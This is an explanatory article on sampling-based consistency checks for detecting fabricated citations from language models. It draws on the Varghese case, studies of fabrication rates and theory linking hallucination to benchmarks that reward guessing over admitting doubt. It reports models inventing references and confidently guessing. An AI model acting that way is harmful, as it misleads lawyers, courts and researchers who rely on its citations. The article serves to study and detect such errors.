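# Sampling-based uncertainty estimation for detecting hallucinated citations

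## What a fabricated citation is and why repeating the question may expose it

A fabricated citation refers to a source that does not exist, sometimes by combining details from different sources. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes produce fabricated citations when users ask for references, and these look just like genuine ones. The sure way to catch one is to check it against a database, a search engine or the source itself. In sampling-based uncertainty estimation, you ask the model the same or a related question several times, in fresh sessions, and treat disagreement among the answers as a warning. This kind of test, called a consistency check, requires no outside record.

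Legal citations are a convenient first example because each part has a fixed meaning. In *Aves v. Shah*, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993), the names are the parties. "F.2d" is the second series of the Federal Reporter, which prints decisions of the US federal courts of appeals. The decision begins on page 762 of volume 997, and the passage the writer relies on is on page 767. The parentheses contain the court and the year; "10th Cir." is the Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit, one of the regional appeal courts. This case is real, and Counsel Stack, an online collection of court decisions, lists its filing date as June 28, 1993.

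*Varghese v. China Southern Airlines Co., Ltd.*, 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019) has the form of a real case citation, but ChatGPT made it up. Many of the details in the citation and the supposed opinion are real, though no actual case combines them. Federal judge Castel examined them in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), where he sanctioned the lawyers who had cited the case. The clerk of the Eleventh Circuit found no party named Varghese in the court's electronic files, which go back to 2010. Volume 925 exists, but page 1339 falls within *J.D. v. Azar*, a decision of a different court. The docket number on the supposed opinion belongs to *Cornea v. U.S. Attorney General*. Two of the three judges on the supposed panel sit on the Eleventh Circuit, and the third sits on the Fifth.

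Fabricated citations often combine parts of real ones. *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "Privacy-Preserving Attribute-Based Access Control in Cloud Computing". No such paper exists, but one with nearly the same title is about grid computing and another is called "Access Control in Cloud Computing", so the model may have spliced them. A scholarly reference also includes authors, a journal or conference, a year and often an identifier such as a DOI (a permanent code that leads to the paper online), and each of these can be wrong separately. The patterns described in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) include a real venue paired with a title it never published, surnames from the right field recombined into a list that matches no actual paper, and a correctly formatted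 DOI that leads nowhere.

### Three kinds of error

The fake *Varghese* opinion cited other cases, and those citations fail in three ways. Some name a source that does not exist. There is no *Holliday v. Atl. Capital Corp.*, and the page cited for it contains *Gibbs v. Maxwell House*. Others give the wrong details for a real source. *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines* is a 1996 Supreme Court decision at 516 U.S. 217, but the fake opinion cited it as a 2008 Eleventh Circuit decision at 516 F.3d 1237. Others misrepresent what the source says. The fake opinion gave the correct name and citation for *In re Rimstat* but used it as authority on the bankruptcy stay. The case is a ruling on sanctions for attorney misconduct and does not discuss the stay.

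The line between a nonexistent source and a real one with wrong details is less firm than these examples suggest. A workable test is whether a reader can still tell which real source the citation refers to. *Zicherman* passes because the name leads to one decision, while *Varghese* fails because it leads to no source. Published studies draw the line in different places. In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), Ansari counts both a real title with false authors and a false title with real authors as "partial attribute corruption", a type of fabrication. He has a separate category for a valid identifier attached to the wrong paper, which is easy to miss because a reader who clicks the link does find a paper. Other studies judge by the title alone. Fabrication rates from two papers are therefore rarely directly comparable.

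Misrepresenting a real source is a separate, older problem. In *How Are Citations Wrong?*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sort these errors into nine categories, including a changed number (30% of participants becomes 50%), a reversed finding, and a result about Twitter extended to all social media. They also cite Jergas and Baethge's 2015 review of human-written medical articles, which put the total rate of quotation errors at 25.4%. A consistency check that asks whether a source exists or who wrote it cannot detect these errors. A model's answers about *In re Rimstat* could all be consistent and correct, and the citation would still mislead the court.

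### How often models fabricate

The fabrication rate depends heavily on the model. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) recounts an early count in which Walters and Wilder had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked the 636 references by hand. They found that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were complete fabrications.

Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, ran a much larger test in April and July 2026. They took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, replaced one reference in each with a placeholder, and asked 26 models from eight developers to supply the missing reference in full without web search. The researchers then searched four bibliographic indexes for every title and reviewed the near matches by hand. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% gave a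 title that matched no paper, which the researchers counted as fabricated. Another 30.9% named a real paper with an identifier that led to it, 12.0% named a real paper without such an identifier, and in the remaining 1.7% the model declined to answer.

Newer models did better. The fabricated share was 35.3% for the five first released in 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest share of any single model, 10.2%, partly because it declined 52.1% of the time. Of the answers it did give, 21.3% were fabrications.

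Wrong details were also very common. Among the real papers with a working identifier, the journal was right in 97.1% of cases and the year in 95.8%, but the author list was right in only 51.7%. When the list was wrong, the first author was typically correct and the model had invented the rest. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named real papers about equally often (77.6% and 76.6% of responses), but Opus got the authors right in 78.7% of those and Sonnet in 28.7%. This is a problem for any check that asks a model who wrote a paper and compares the answers, because an inconsistent author list may well belong to a paper that exists.

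These rates are probably higher than an ordinary user would see. Fifty of the 69 passages had a fabricated reference when they were published, so the set may over-represent passages for which a suitable source is hard to name. Many chatbots can also now search the web, although *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that models with access to real search results still fabricated 3–13% of the web addresses they cited. The same paper gives Ansari's breakdown of 100 fabricated citations that had passed peer review at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Of these, 66% were completely invented and 27% mixed real and false details.

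### Why a model guesses

A language model writes by predicting the next word (strictly the next token, which may be a piece of a word). Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to each possible continuation, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the steps:

$$p(w_1 w_2 \ldots w_n) = \prod_i p(w_i \mid w_1 \ldots w_{i-1})$$

A language model can pick each word at random, in proportion to the candidates' probabilities, so two runs of the same question may give different answers. One answer drawn this way in a fresh session is a sample. A setting called temperature controls how often the model picks less probable words. At temperature $T$, each probability $p$ becomes $p^{1/T}$, rescaled so that the total is one. For example, three candidates for a page number might have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At temperature 1 these stay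 the same, at 0.5 they become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at zero the model always takes the leading candidate. Repeating a question at temperature zero therefore reveals almost nothing about the model's uncertainty, because a leading candidate with probability 0.6 comes back as reliably as one with 0.99. For this reason, Agrawal and colleagues set the temperature to 1 whenever they drew several answers.

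This procedure does not stop when the fact is missing. A number nearly always follows "925 F.3d", so the model writes one. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) turn this observation into a theorem about pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text.

Their argument compares writing true statements with recognising them. Imagine a quiz in which half the items are valid statements and half are random plausible errors. Any language model can take the quiz, if one counts a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors. Write $\mathrm{err}$ for the share of the model's own output that is wrong, $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{quiz}}$ for its error rate on the quiz, and $|V|$ for the number of valid statements.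 Then

$$\mathrm{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{quiz}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The last two terms are usually small. For a birthday, the fraction is small because there are 364 wrong dates for each right one. The term $\delta$ measures miscalibration, which is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to its "valid" statements and the share of such statements in real text. Pretraining pushes $\delta$ towards zero. The bound therefore depends mainly on the model's error rate on the quiz. Where the facts follow no pattern and the training text does not contain them, the model can do no better than chance on the quiz, so its error rate there is near one half and the bound on wrong output approaches one.

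Kalai and colleagues derive a simpler rule for arbitrary facts. The error rate after pretraining should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no errors. Models rarely get country capitals wrong, since these appear many times.

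A model could escape the bound by answering "I don't know", and later stages of training could in principle teach it to. Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks discourage this, because they give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, at 20.6% compared with 16.0%. But o4-mini got 76.8% of the questions wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 20.8% wrong and left the rest unanswered.

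Citations fit the theory less neatly than birthdays do, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. Authors publicise their work, so a reference tends to appear many times, on web pages, in CVs and in other papers' bibliographies, and the rule about one-off facts would predict few errors. They suggest that a neural network stores such records less well than a database of titles does. Frequency still seems to matter. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) reports a finding by Niimi (2025) that accuracy rises with a paper's citation count, and adds that titles are the most accurate field and DOIs the least. A plausible explanation is that some parts of a reference recur more often than others. The title and first author appear in nearly every mention, while "et al." replaces later coauthors. That would also explain the invented coauthors in the biomedical test.

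### What a consistency check assumes

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same work, opens with a small experiment. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn, but even a reader who didn't know that could tell something was wrong, because the three answers disagree.

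Every consistency check assumes that a model's answers stay the same when it remembers a fact and vary when it invents one. Agrawal and colleagues apply this to references. If a model names the same authors each time it is asked about a paper, it probably met the paper in training, and if the names change, it probably did not. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, from the Oxford machine-learning group OATML, builds this assumption into its definition of a "confabulation", an error in which the model makes something up for no particular reason. The key sign is that the answer changes when the question is repeated.

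If a model's possible answers have probabilities $p_1, p_2, \ldots$, two independent samples match with probability $\sum_i p_i^2$. A model that has memorised a page number might put 0.95 on it, in which case two samples match at least 90% of the time. A model that has not memorised it might spread its probability evenly over twenty candidates, in which case they match 5% of the time. But if a model puts 0.95 on a wrong page number, the samples also match at least 90% of the time, because the sum does not depend on which answer is true.

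The assumption therefore concerns how the model distributes probability across possible answers when it lacks a fact, which does not depend directly on whether a case or paper exists. A strong association can concentrate that probability on a false answer. For example, a made-up title that resembles a famous book can produce the same wrong authors each time. OATML warns that its method will miss errors that a model has learned in training.

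The Nature paper by Kalai and colleagues allows a rough estimate of how often the assumption holds. They had four models answer each SimpleQA question twice and then judge whether the two answers were consistent. If a model judged them consistent, its first answer counted. Otherwise, it abstained. The paper reports accuracy and a net score (right answers minus wrong ones), so subtracting the net score from accuracy gives the share of wrong answers.

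| Model | Right, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, no check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

For three of the models, the check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers along with some right ones, which is a good result for one extra sample. For Claude Opus 4.5 it removed only about a third. One likely reason is that this model had already left about a third of the questions unanswered, which excluded its least certain guesses before the check began. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, expect this to become more common. As models admit doubt more readily, more of their remaining errors will be confident ones, which are harder to detect by comparing outputs. Kim and colleagues use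 "confabulation" in nearly the opposite sense to OATML, for an error that no rewording or change of settings corrects. A consistency check would still catch such an error if the model gave a different wrong answer each time. SimpleQA tests short facts, not references, so the proportions may not carry over to citations.

### Measuring a detector

Most checks measure how much the samples disagree about each citation and use the result as a suspicion score. Suppose a check scores eight citations from 0 (all samples agree) to 1. The three fabricated citations score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, and the five real ones score 0.7, 0.3, 0.2, 0 and 0.

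The usual measure of such a detector is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that it scores a random fabricated citation as more suspect than a random real one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The three fabricated and five real citations here form 15 pairs. The fabrication at 0.9 outscores all five real citations, the one at 0.6 outscores four, and the one at 0.1 outscores two. The detector therefore ranks 11 of the 15 pairs correctly, which gives an AUROC of 0.73.

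A user also needs a cut-off above which a score triggers a warning. Two more measures show how well a cut-off works. Precision is the share of warnings that are correct, and recall is the share of fabrications that get a warning. With a cut-off of 0.8, the only warning is for a fabrication, so precision is 100%, but recall is one in three. With a cut-off of 0.25, two of the four warnings are correct, so precision drops to 50%, while recall rises to two in three. The remaining fabrication scores only 0.1 because the samples nearly all agree on it, and a cut-off low enough to catch it would also trigger warnings for three real citations.

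Unlike precision, AUROC does not depend on how common fabrications are. If the list held fifty real citations instead of five, with the same spread of scores, the AUROC would still be 0.73, but precision at the cut-off of 0.25 would fall from 50% to 9%.

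## What to ask the model again

The scores in a consistency check depend on which question you ask the model repeatedly. Suppose a chatbot cites *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* when asked for legal authority. You could repeat the request in new sessions and see whether it cites *Varghese* again. You could also ask whether the case exists, which is a direct query. Or you could ask for a detail, such as the judge who wrote the opinion, and see whether the answers match, which is an indirect query.

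### Repeating the request

You can send the same prompt several times, each in a new session, and collect all the citations. You then merge the entries that refer to the same source and count how many runs contain each source. A citation that appears in only one run is suspect.

This check raises many false alarms, because "cite a case on this point" usually has many correct answers. Suppose ten real decisions support the point, and the model has memorised all ten and picks one at random each time. The chance that its first case returns in at least one of two further runs is $1 - 0.9^2$, or 19%, so the check would flag a real, memorised case 81% of the time. Asking for a particular case's first page avoids this problem, because only one answer is right.

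Real citations do often fail to return. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, 28.6% of the citations that a model gave in only one of three runs were real. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GhostCite*, asked 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science and made each request 4 to 12 times. They measured how often titles recurred with a stability score:

$$\text{stability} = 1 - \frac{\text{distinct titles}}{\text{total citations}}$$

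The score is zero if no title repeats. Real citations were more stable than fabricated ones for every model. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest scores, 0.58 for real citations and 0.23 for fabricated ones. On average, each real title appeared about 2.4 times and each fabricated title about 1.3 times. GPT-5 scored 0.51 and 0.04, so a real title appeared about twice and a fabricated one hardly ever recurred.

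So the assumption that invented citations vary held up fairly well. Topaz and colleagues report a similar result for biomedical passages, many of which had contained a fabricated reference when published. Models that fabricated a reference for such a passage generally produced a different one. The check is weaker for real sources, because they may not recur either. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, the titles that recurred most were famous ones, such as the "U-Net" paper in computer vision. A lawyer who relied on this check would probably keep the leading precedents but lose some little-known decisions that fit the facts better.

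Asking for a longer list each time could give every real source more chances to appear, but the additional entries may be less accurate. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) had nine open models list 5, 10 or 15 references at a time and found that accuracy was highest for the first two entries, then dropped sharply. For one Mistral model, the share of correct titles fell from 52.7% in lists of five to 34.1% in lists of fifteen. Xu and colleagues asked for 10, 20 or 30 references and found no consistent effect of length, so the drop in accuracy may depend on the model or the range of lengths.

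### Asking about one citation

Direct and indirect queries both start from a specific citation, which avoids the problem of many valid answers. Agrawal and colleagues introduced indirect queries for references and compared them with direct ones.

For a direct query, they gave the model a title and asked whether the reference existed, using three wordings. One was the question alone, another added that a language model or an assistant had produced the reference, and the third also included other references for comparison. They sampled ten answers for each wording and used the share containing "yes" as the score, counting empty or unusable answers as "no".

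This score measures how often the model says the source exists, not how much its answers agree. Ten "no" answers agree perfectly, yet they make the citation as suspect as it can be. Since there are only two possible answers, a slight bias towards one can look like knowledge, and Agrawal and colleagues warn that chat models can be strongly biased towards one answer under a particular wording.

For an indirect query, the researchers first asked the model three times who wrote the paper with a given title, telling it to return only names. They then used an overlap prompt to have the model compare its answers two at a time and estimate how much the lists overlapped, from 0 to 100%, ignoring small differences such as middle initials and accents. The average overlap was the title's score, and a low score suggested that the title was hallucinated. For "Communication Complexity and Applications: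 A Survey", one answer listed Mark Braverman and three others, another listed Ran Gelles and two others, and the model estimated the overlap at 0%. The researchers had first tried comparing the names as strings of characters but found this inaccurate.

Any answer that was not a list of authors, such as "I could not find a specific reference", received an overlap of 0. Without this rule, three identical refusals would look like perfect agreement. But the rule also makes a real paper look fabricated when the model declines to guess who wrote it.

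An open question has the advantage that wrong answers can differ in more ways. Two guesses at a yes-or-no question often match by chance, but two invented lists of names rarely do.

### Why each sample needs its own session

In a chat, a model predicts each word from text that includes its earlier answers. If the first answer names Ran Gelles and you repeat the question in the same chat, the model is likely to repeat the name, so a match shows mainly that it can copy. A repeated question may also read as a complaint and lead the model to replace a right answer with a wrong one. Starting a new chat is usually enough to keep the first answer from influencing the second, but some chatbots carry notes from one chat to the next, and you would need to turn that feature off.

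Agrawal and colleagues compare their method to police interviews, in which detectives question witnesses separately and ask open questions. A detective might ask each witness to describe what a suspect was holding, because "was he holding a gun in his right hand?" invites a yes from someone who did not see. The separate interviews correspond to separate sessions, and the open question to the indirect query. The researchers expected that a model would be less likely to name the same authors for a nonexistent paper each time than to keep saying that the paper exists.

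### The 2023 comparison

To test this, Agrawal and colleagues chose 200 topics at random from the 543 in a standard classification of computer science and asked each of six models for five titles per topic, or 1,000 titles per model. They searched for each title in quotation marks with the Bing search engine and labelled it fabricated if there were no results. Four computer scientists checked 100 of GPT-4's titles by hand. One agreed with all 100 labels, and the other three agreed with 99 each.

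GPT-4 had the lowest fabrication rate, 46.8%, followed by ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) at 59.6%. The rates for Meta's Llama 2 were 68.3% with 7 billion parameters, 76.7% with 13 billion and 66.2% with 70 billion, and GPT-3's rate was 73.6%. Each model was then tested only on the titles it had generated, so the test titles differed between models.

Agrawal and colleagues consider the indirect query and the best direct query similarly effective for GPT-4, with AUROCs of 0.878 and 0.887. That direct query asked only whether the title existed. For ChatGPT and the largest Llama, the indirect query was clearly better, and using it to filter a reading list left fewer fabrications among the titles that passed. No query worked well on GPT-3 and the two smaller Llamas. Averaging the direct and indirect scores gave the highest AUROC for every model, which suggests that the two kinds of query produce partly different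 errors.

The paper also gives the indirect scores for random samples of 30 fabricated and 30 real titles from two of the models:

| Titles | Overlap of 0 | In between | Complete overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, fabricated | 26 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4, real | 2 | 9 | 19 |
| ChatGPT, fabricated | 23 | 6 | 1 |
| ChatGPT, real | 8 | 11 | 11 |

In these small samples, only one of each model's 30 fabricated titles got a complete overlap, so complete agreement was strong evidence that a title existed. The opposite error, a low score for a real title, was much more common, especially with ChatGPT, which gave three unrelated answers for 8 of its 30 real titles. Complete disagreement was therefore good evidence against a title with GPT-4 but weaker evidence with ChatGPT.

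Running all the queries on GPT-4 cost about seven US cents per title. The researchers called their methods only partially reliable and too expensive to be practical, and noted that looking the titles up in a publication index would be more accurate.

All six models are long out of date, and later work has tested parts of the method separately. Xu and colleagues ran a direct query on 13 newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The 50 valid and 50 invalid references came from their own audit of published conference papers. The models had web search and step-by-step reasoning, and had to judge whether the title, authors, year and venue were all accurate. Average accuracy was 38%, below the 50% expected by chance. On average, the models accepted 30% of the valid references and rejected 46% of the invalid ones. If every answer was a usable yes or no, they accepted invalid references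 more often than valid ones. Only Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 did better than chance, at 56%, by rejecting nearly everything, including 44 of the 50 valid references.

This is a warning about direct queries, but it does not overturn the 2023 result. The invalid references had already passed peer review, so they were probably more convincing than a typical invention. A real paper with a wrong author or year also counted as invalid, so the models had a harder task than judging whether a title exists. The models gave only one answer per reference, so the references could not be ranked by their share of "yes" answers. Xu and colleagues did not try indirect queries on the same references, so their test cannot show which kind of query works better on newer models.

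### Invented titles with consistent authors

GPT-4 invented the title "Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making". When the researchers asked three times who wrote it, the model each time named Frederick Hillier and Gerald Lieberman, who wrote the real book *Introduction to Operations Research*. For another invented title, "Exploratory Data Analysis and the Role of Visualization", two of the three answers were John Tukey, who wrote the classic *Exploratory Data Analysis*.

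In the detective analogy, the witnesses have separate memories, so their agreement is independent evidence if they haven't compared stories. But three samples from one model are more like three interviews with one witness who forgets each interview before the next. If a title reminds that witness of a famous book, it will probably do so every time. Using separate sessions stops one answer from influencing another, but it can't remove an association that all the answers share.

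The two fabricated titles in the table with complete overlap both resemble real titles. GPT-4's "Enterprise Modeling: Tackling Business Challenges with the 4EM Approach" is close to the real *Enterprise Modeling with 4EM: Perspectives and Method*. ChatGPT's "Design and Implementation of Digital Libraries: Technological Challenges and Solutions" adds a subtitle to a real title.

A similar real title does not always have this effect. "Cyber-physical systems: A Survey and Future Research Directions on Sensor and Actuator Integration" scored 0, although a real paper is called "Cyber-physical systems: A survey". The model probably also needs to have firmly memorized who wrote the real work, as it would have for a standard textbook. Some agreement has no obvious source. GPT-4's "Digital Decisions: The Intersection of e-Government and American Federalism" had an overlap of 0.78, but the researchers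 found no close match for it.

Newer models still blend titles in this way. In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2025) asked GPT-4.1 for 100 computer science references. One was "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives", credited to Ian Goodfellow and colleagues. Goodfellow's group wrote two heavily cited papers with almost the same main title, but neither is a review. Niimi suggests that the records of well-known papers with similar titles interfere with each other in the model. An indirect query about this title would very likely return Goodfellow's name each time, so the check would wrongly pass the reference.

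Direct queries can also fail when a title is plausible. Agrawal and colleagues found that models sometimes affirmed an invented survey or book chapter on a real topic, and models can also affirm invented court cases.

### Real papers whose authors the model cannot recall

The opposite error is flagging a real paper as hallucinated. GPT-4 produced the title "Concurrent Separation Logic for Pipelined Parallelization", which exists, but its three answers about the authors had nothing in common. A model may have seen a title often enough to reproduce it without learning who wrote the paper.

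The 2023 study probably understates this problem. The models generated all of its real titles, so they had at least some information about those papers and books. A bibliography from another source will include many works that the model has little information about.

In *Dreaming Up Authors*, Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the titles and years of 9,108 real papers from eight fields and asked for the authors. Their error measure is the number of invented and missing names divided by the number of distinct names in the true and generated lists combined, so 0 is a perfect answer and 1 means that no name was right. For papers with at most two citations, the average error was above 0.98 for all three models. For the most cited papers, it fell to 0.36 for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and 0.17 for Claude. Little-cited papers are common. Of the 1.9 million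 papers from which the sample was drawn, 37% had at most two citations, and the median was seven.

These figures do not translate directly into false-alarm rates. The prompt did not offer "I don't know" as an answer, which may have inflated the errors. The researchers also measured whether answers were correct, whereas an indirect query checks whether they match, and a model could in principle repeat the same wrong list. But an error near 1 means that the model's answers contained almost no correct names that could match. Inconsistent author lists are therefore weak evidence that an obscure paper is fabricated, but much stronger evidence that a supposed classic is, since a model should be able to name a real classic's authors correctly.

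GPT-4o could often recognise authors it could not name. Zhong and colleagues showed it a paper's true author list alongside three lists of the same length from the same field. Even for papers with at most two citations, it scored 79% after a correction for lucky guesses. You could try to check a citation by asking the model which of four author lists belongs to the title, with the cited authors as one option. However, if the same model invented the citation, it probably chose authors who suit the title, and it might pick them again for that reason. Zhong and colleagues used only real papers, so their results do not show whether this would happen.

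### Which detail to ask for

A good detail for an indirect query has one right answer, which a model trained on the source is likely to reproduce and which can't be guessed from the citation.

Authors are hard to guess, but they are also hard for models to recall. In the test by Chen and colleagues, they were the least accurate field for all nine models, with fewer than 14% correct in lists of fifteen references. The first author is easier than the full list. When GPT-4o named at least one author correctly in the test by Zhong and colleagues, it missed the first author 42% of the time and the tenth 71% of the time. The models also added names to short lists, giving an average of 2.5 names for single-author papers, of which 2.3 were wrong. Asking only for the first author should therefore cause fewer false alarms than comparing whole lists, although models are also most likely to attach a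 famous name to an invented title.

The publication year is a poor detail to ask for again. Niimi found that, among references in which GPT-4.1 named a real paper but got some details wrong, titles and first authors became more accurate as citation counts rose, while coauthors and journals improved only from around 1,000 citations. The year's accuracy was unrelated to citation count. Niimi suspects that the model infers the year from when research on the topic was most active. If so, its answers would cluster around the same few years whether or not the paper exists. The finding comes from 68 references and one model, but the reasoning applies to any detail the model could guess from the topic.

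Agrawal and colleagues suggest also asking for the year and venue, but note that the same paper may appear online, at a workshop, at a conference and in a journal, in different years. Two different answers could then both be right. They also suggest asking for "notable, distinguishing details" of the source. A DOI has only one right value and is almost impossible to guess, but models vary a lot in whether they remember DOIs. In lists of fifteen references, Qwen2.5-32B gave the correct DOI for 53.5%, and no other model that Chen and colleagues tested exceeded 30%.

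Asking about more than one detail of a citation probably helps. Chen and colleagues trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activity to detect citation errors. A classifier trained on one citation field, such as the venue, worked well on that field but was close to chance on the others. This suggests that errors in different fields are largely separate inside the model, so a consistent year is little evidence that the authors are real.

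*Consistency Is the Key* (Gupta, Panicker and colleagues, 2025) automates the choice of details. The program picks out the names, dates and numbers in an answer, turns each one into a question, puts it to a model, and compares the new answer with the original. A second step discards matches in which the model's most likely words had nearly equal probabilities, which suggests a guess. The method came first or second in all eight comparisons with other detectors, on general-knowledge questions and short biographies. Gupta and colleagues did not test it on citations. In a citation, a mismatch would often mean that a detail is wrong, not that the source doesn't exist. Even the 2026 models that Topaz and colleagues tested got every field right in only 31.8% of responses.

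These studies all used scholarly works or general questions, so the choice of what to ask about a court case has to come from how lawyers write citations. Asking for the parties doesn't help, because the case name contains them. Asking for the year helps little if the question includes the reporter citation, because volumes are published in order and "925 F.3d" already points to about 2019. A model can often guess the court and the outcome, because there are only 13 federal courts of appeals and most appeals leave the lower court's decision in place.

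Asking for the volume and first page looks more promising. A model can hardly guess both numbers from the case name, court and year, and later opinions that cite the case usually repeat them. The question has to include the court and year because one dispute can produce several decisions under the same name, and it has to name the reporter because a Supreme Court decision appears in several. You could also ask which judge wrote the opinion, but citations rarely include the judge and some opinions are unsigned, so a model might give inconsistent answers about many real cases.

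You could also ask what the case was about. The name *Aves v. Shah* reveals nothing about the dispute, so consistent answers would suggest that the model was trained on text about the case. But the name *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* suggests a passenger suing an airline, and the model could give that answer every time even if no such case existed. It would be better to ask for a fact that the name does not suggest, such as how the lower court ruled and why. The answers would then be whole sentences, which can describe the same ruling without sharing many words.

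## How sampled answers are compared and scored

Two answers can mean the same thing despite different wording, and answers that look almost identical can refer to different sources. A consistency check therefore needs a rule for deciding which answers match and a formula for turning the matches into a score.

### Matching citation fields

The simplest rule counts two answers as a match only if every character is the same. This works for a page number if you tell the model to return nothing else, but it fails for most other parts of a citation. "Tenth Circuit" and "10th Cir." are the same court, and "Gerald J. Lieberman" and "Lieberman, G. J." are the same author. Court decisions also have parallel citations, because several publishers print them. *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines* begins at 516 U.S. 217 in the official reports, at 116 S. Ct. 629 in the Supreme Court Reporter and at 133 L. Ed.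 2d 596 in the Lawyers' Edition. A model that had memorised the case could give a different correct answer each time.

A short program can remove much of this variation before comparison by dropping punctuation, expanding abbreviations from a table, and reducing each author to a surname and initial. Matching parallel citations requires a table of equivalents, unless the question names one reporter.

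Scoring answers by how many characters they share is risky. "925 F.3d 1339" and "925 F.3d 1393" are nearly identical but point to different pages. "Volume 925 of the Federal Reporter, Third Series, page 1339" looks very different from the first citation but means the same thing. It is probably best to split the citation into fields, require an exact match for the volume, page and year, and allow some variation in names and titles.

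A language model can also compare the answers, as Agrawal and colleagues did when scoring the overlap between author lists. This needs no table of abbreviations, but the model introduces its own errors, and each pair requires an extra query. Answers in whole sentences, such as a description of what the lower court decided, can't be compared field by field, so they have to be compared at least partly by meaning.

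### Grouping answers by meaning

In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) proposed that two answers mean the same thing if each implies the other, a test they call bidirectional entailment. "The court affirmed the dismissal" and "the court upheld the dismissal" pass this test. "The court affirmed the dismissal because the claim was late" implies "the court affirmed the dismissal", but the shorter answer doesn't imply the longer one, so the two go into separate groups.

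To run the test, Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa, a small language model trained to classify whether one sentence implies, contradicts or is neutral towards another. The program first attaches the question to each answer, since a word like "Paris" is not a claim on its own. It then compares each answer in turn with the first member of every existing group, in both directions. The answer joins a group if it matches and starts a new one otherwise. To check the method, the researchers labelled 300 answers by hand. DeBERTa's judgements were right for 92.7% of those from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 95.5% of those from CoQA, which contains questions about given passages.

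The program can still separate compatible answers or group different ones. When OATML tested the method on the launch date of BSkyB's digital service, some answers were "1 October 1998" and another was just "1998". The program put them in different groups, although they were compatible, and flagged the question as uncertain. When the question was whether encephalitis inflames the brain or the central nervous system, the program treated the two answers as equivalent. With citations, separating compatible answers seems the more likely error, because one answer may list every author and another may stop at "et al."

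OATML used a looser rule for some of its tests, under which two answers match if at least one implies the other and neither contradicts the other. This solves the BSkyB problem but can group answers that contradict each other. For example, "1998" matches both "1 October 1998" and "3 March 1998". The program compares each new answer only with the first member of a group, so all three end up together if "1998" comes first.

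### From groups to a score

Suppose you ask a model five times for the volume and first page of *Varghese*. Three answers are 925 F.3d 1339, and the other two each give a different page. The groups have sizes 3, 1 and 1, so their shares of the answers are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. A common measure of spread is the entropy, which is zero when all answers agree and rises as they scatter:

$$-(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 + 0.2 \ln 0.2) = 0.95$$

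The unit is the nat, which simply means that the logarithm is the natural one. A simpler measure is pairwise agreement. Five answers form ten pairs, and three of those pairs match, so the agreement is 3 in 10. Five answers can fall into groups in only seven ways:

| Group sizes | Entropy (nats) | Matching pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 10 of 10 |
| 4, 1 | 0.50 | 6 of 10 |
| 3, 2 | 0.67 | 4 of 10 |
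| 3, 1, 1 | 0.95 | 3 of 10 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 1.05 | 2 of 10 |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 1.33 | 1 of 10 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.61 | 0 of 10 |

Pairwise agreement and entropy put the seven rows in the same order, so with five samples they give the same AUROC and counting pairs is enough. With six samples they can differ. Groups of 3 and 3 have the same pairwise agreement as groups of 4, 1 and 1 (6 of 15 pairs) but lower entropy (0.69 compared with 0.87).

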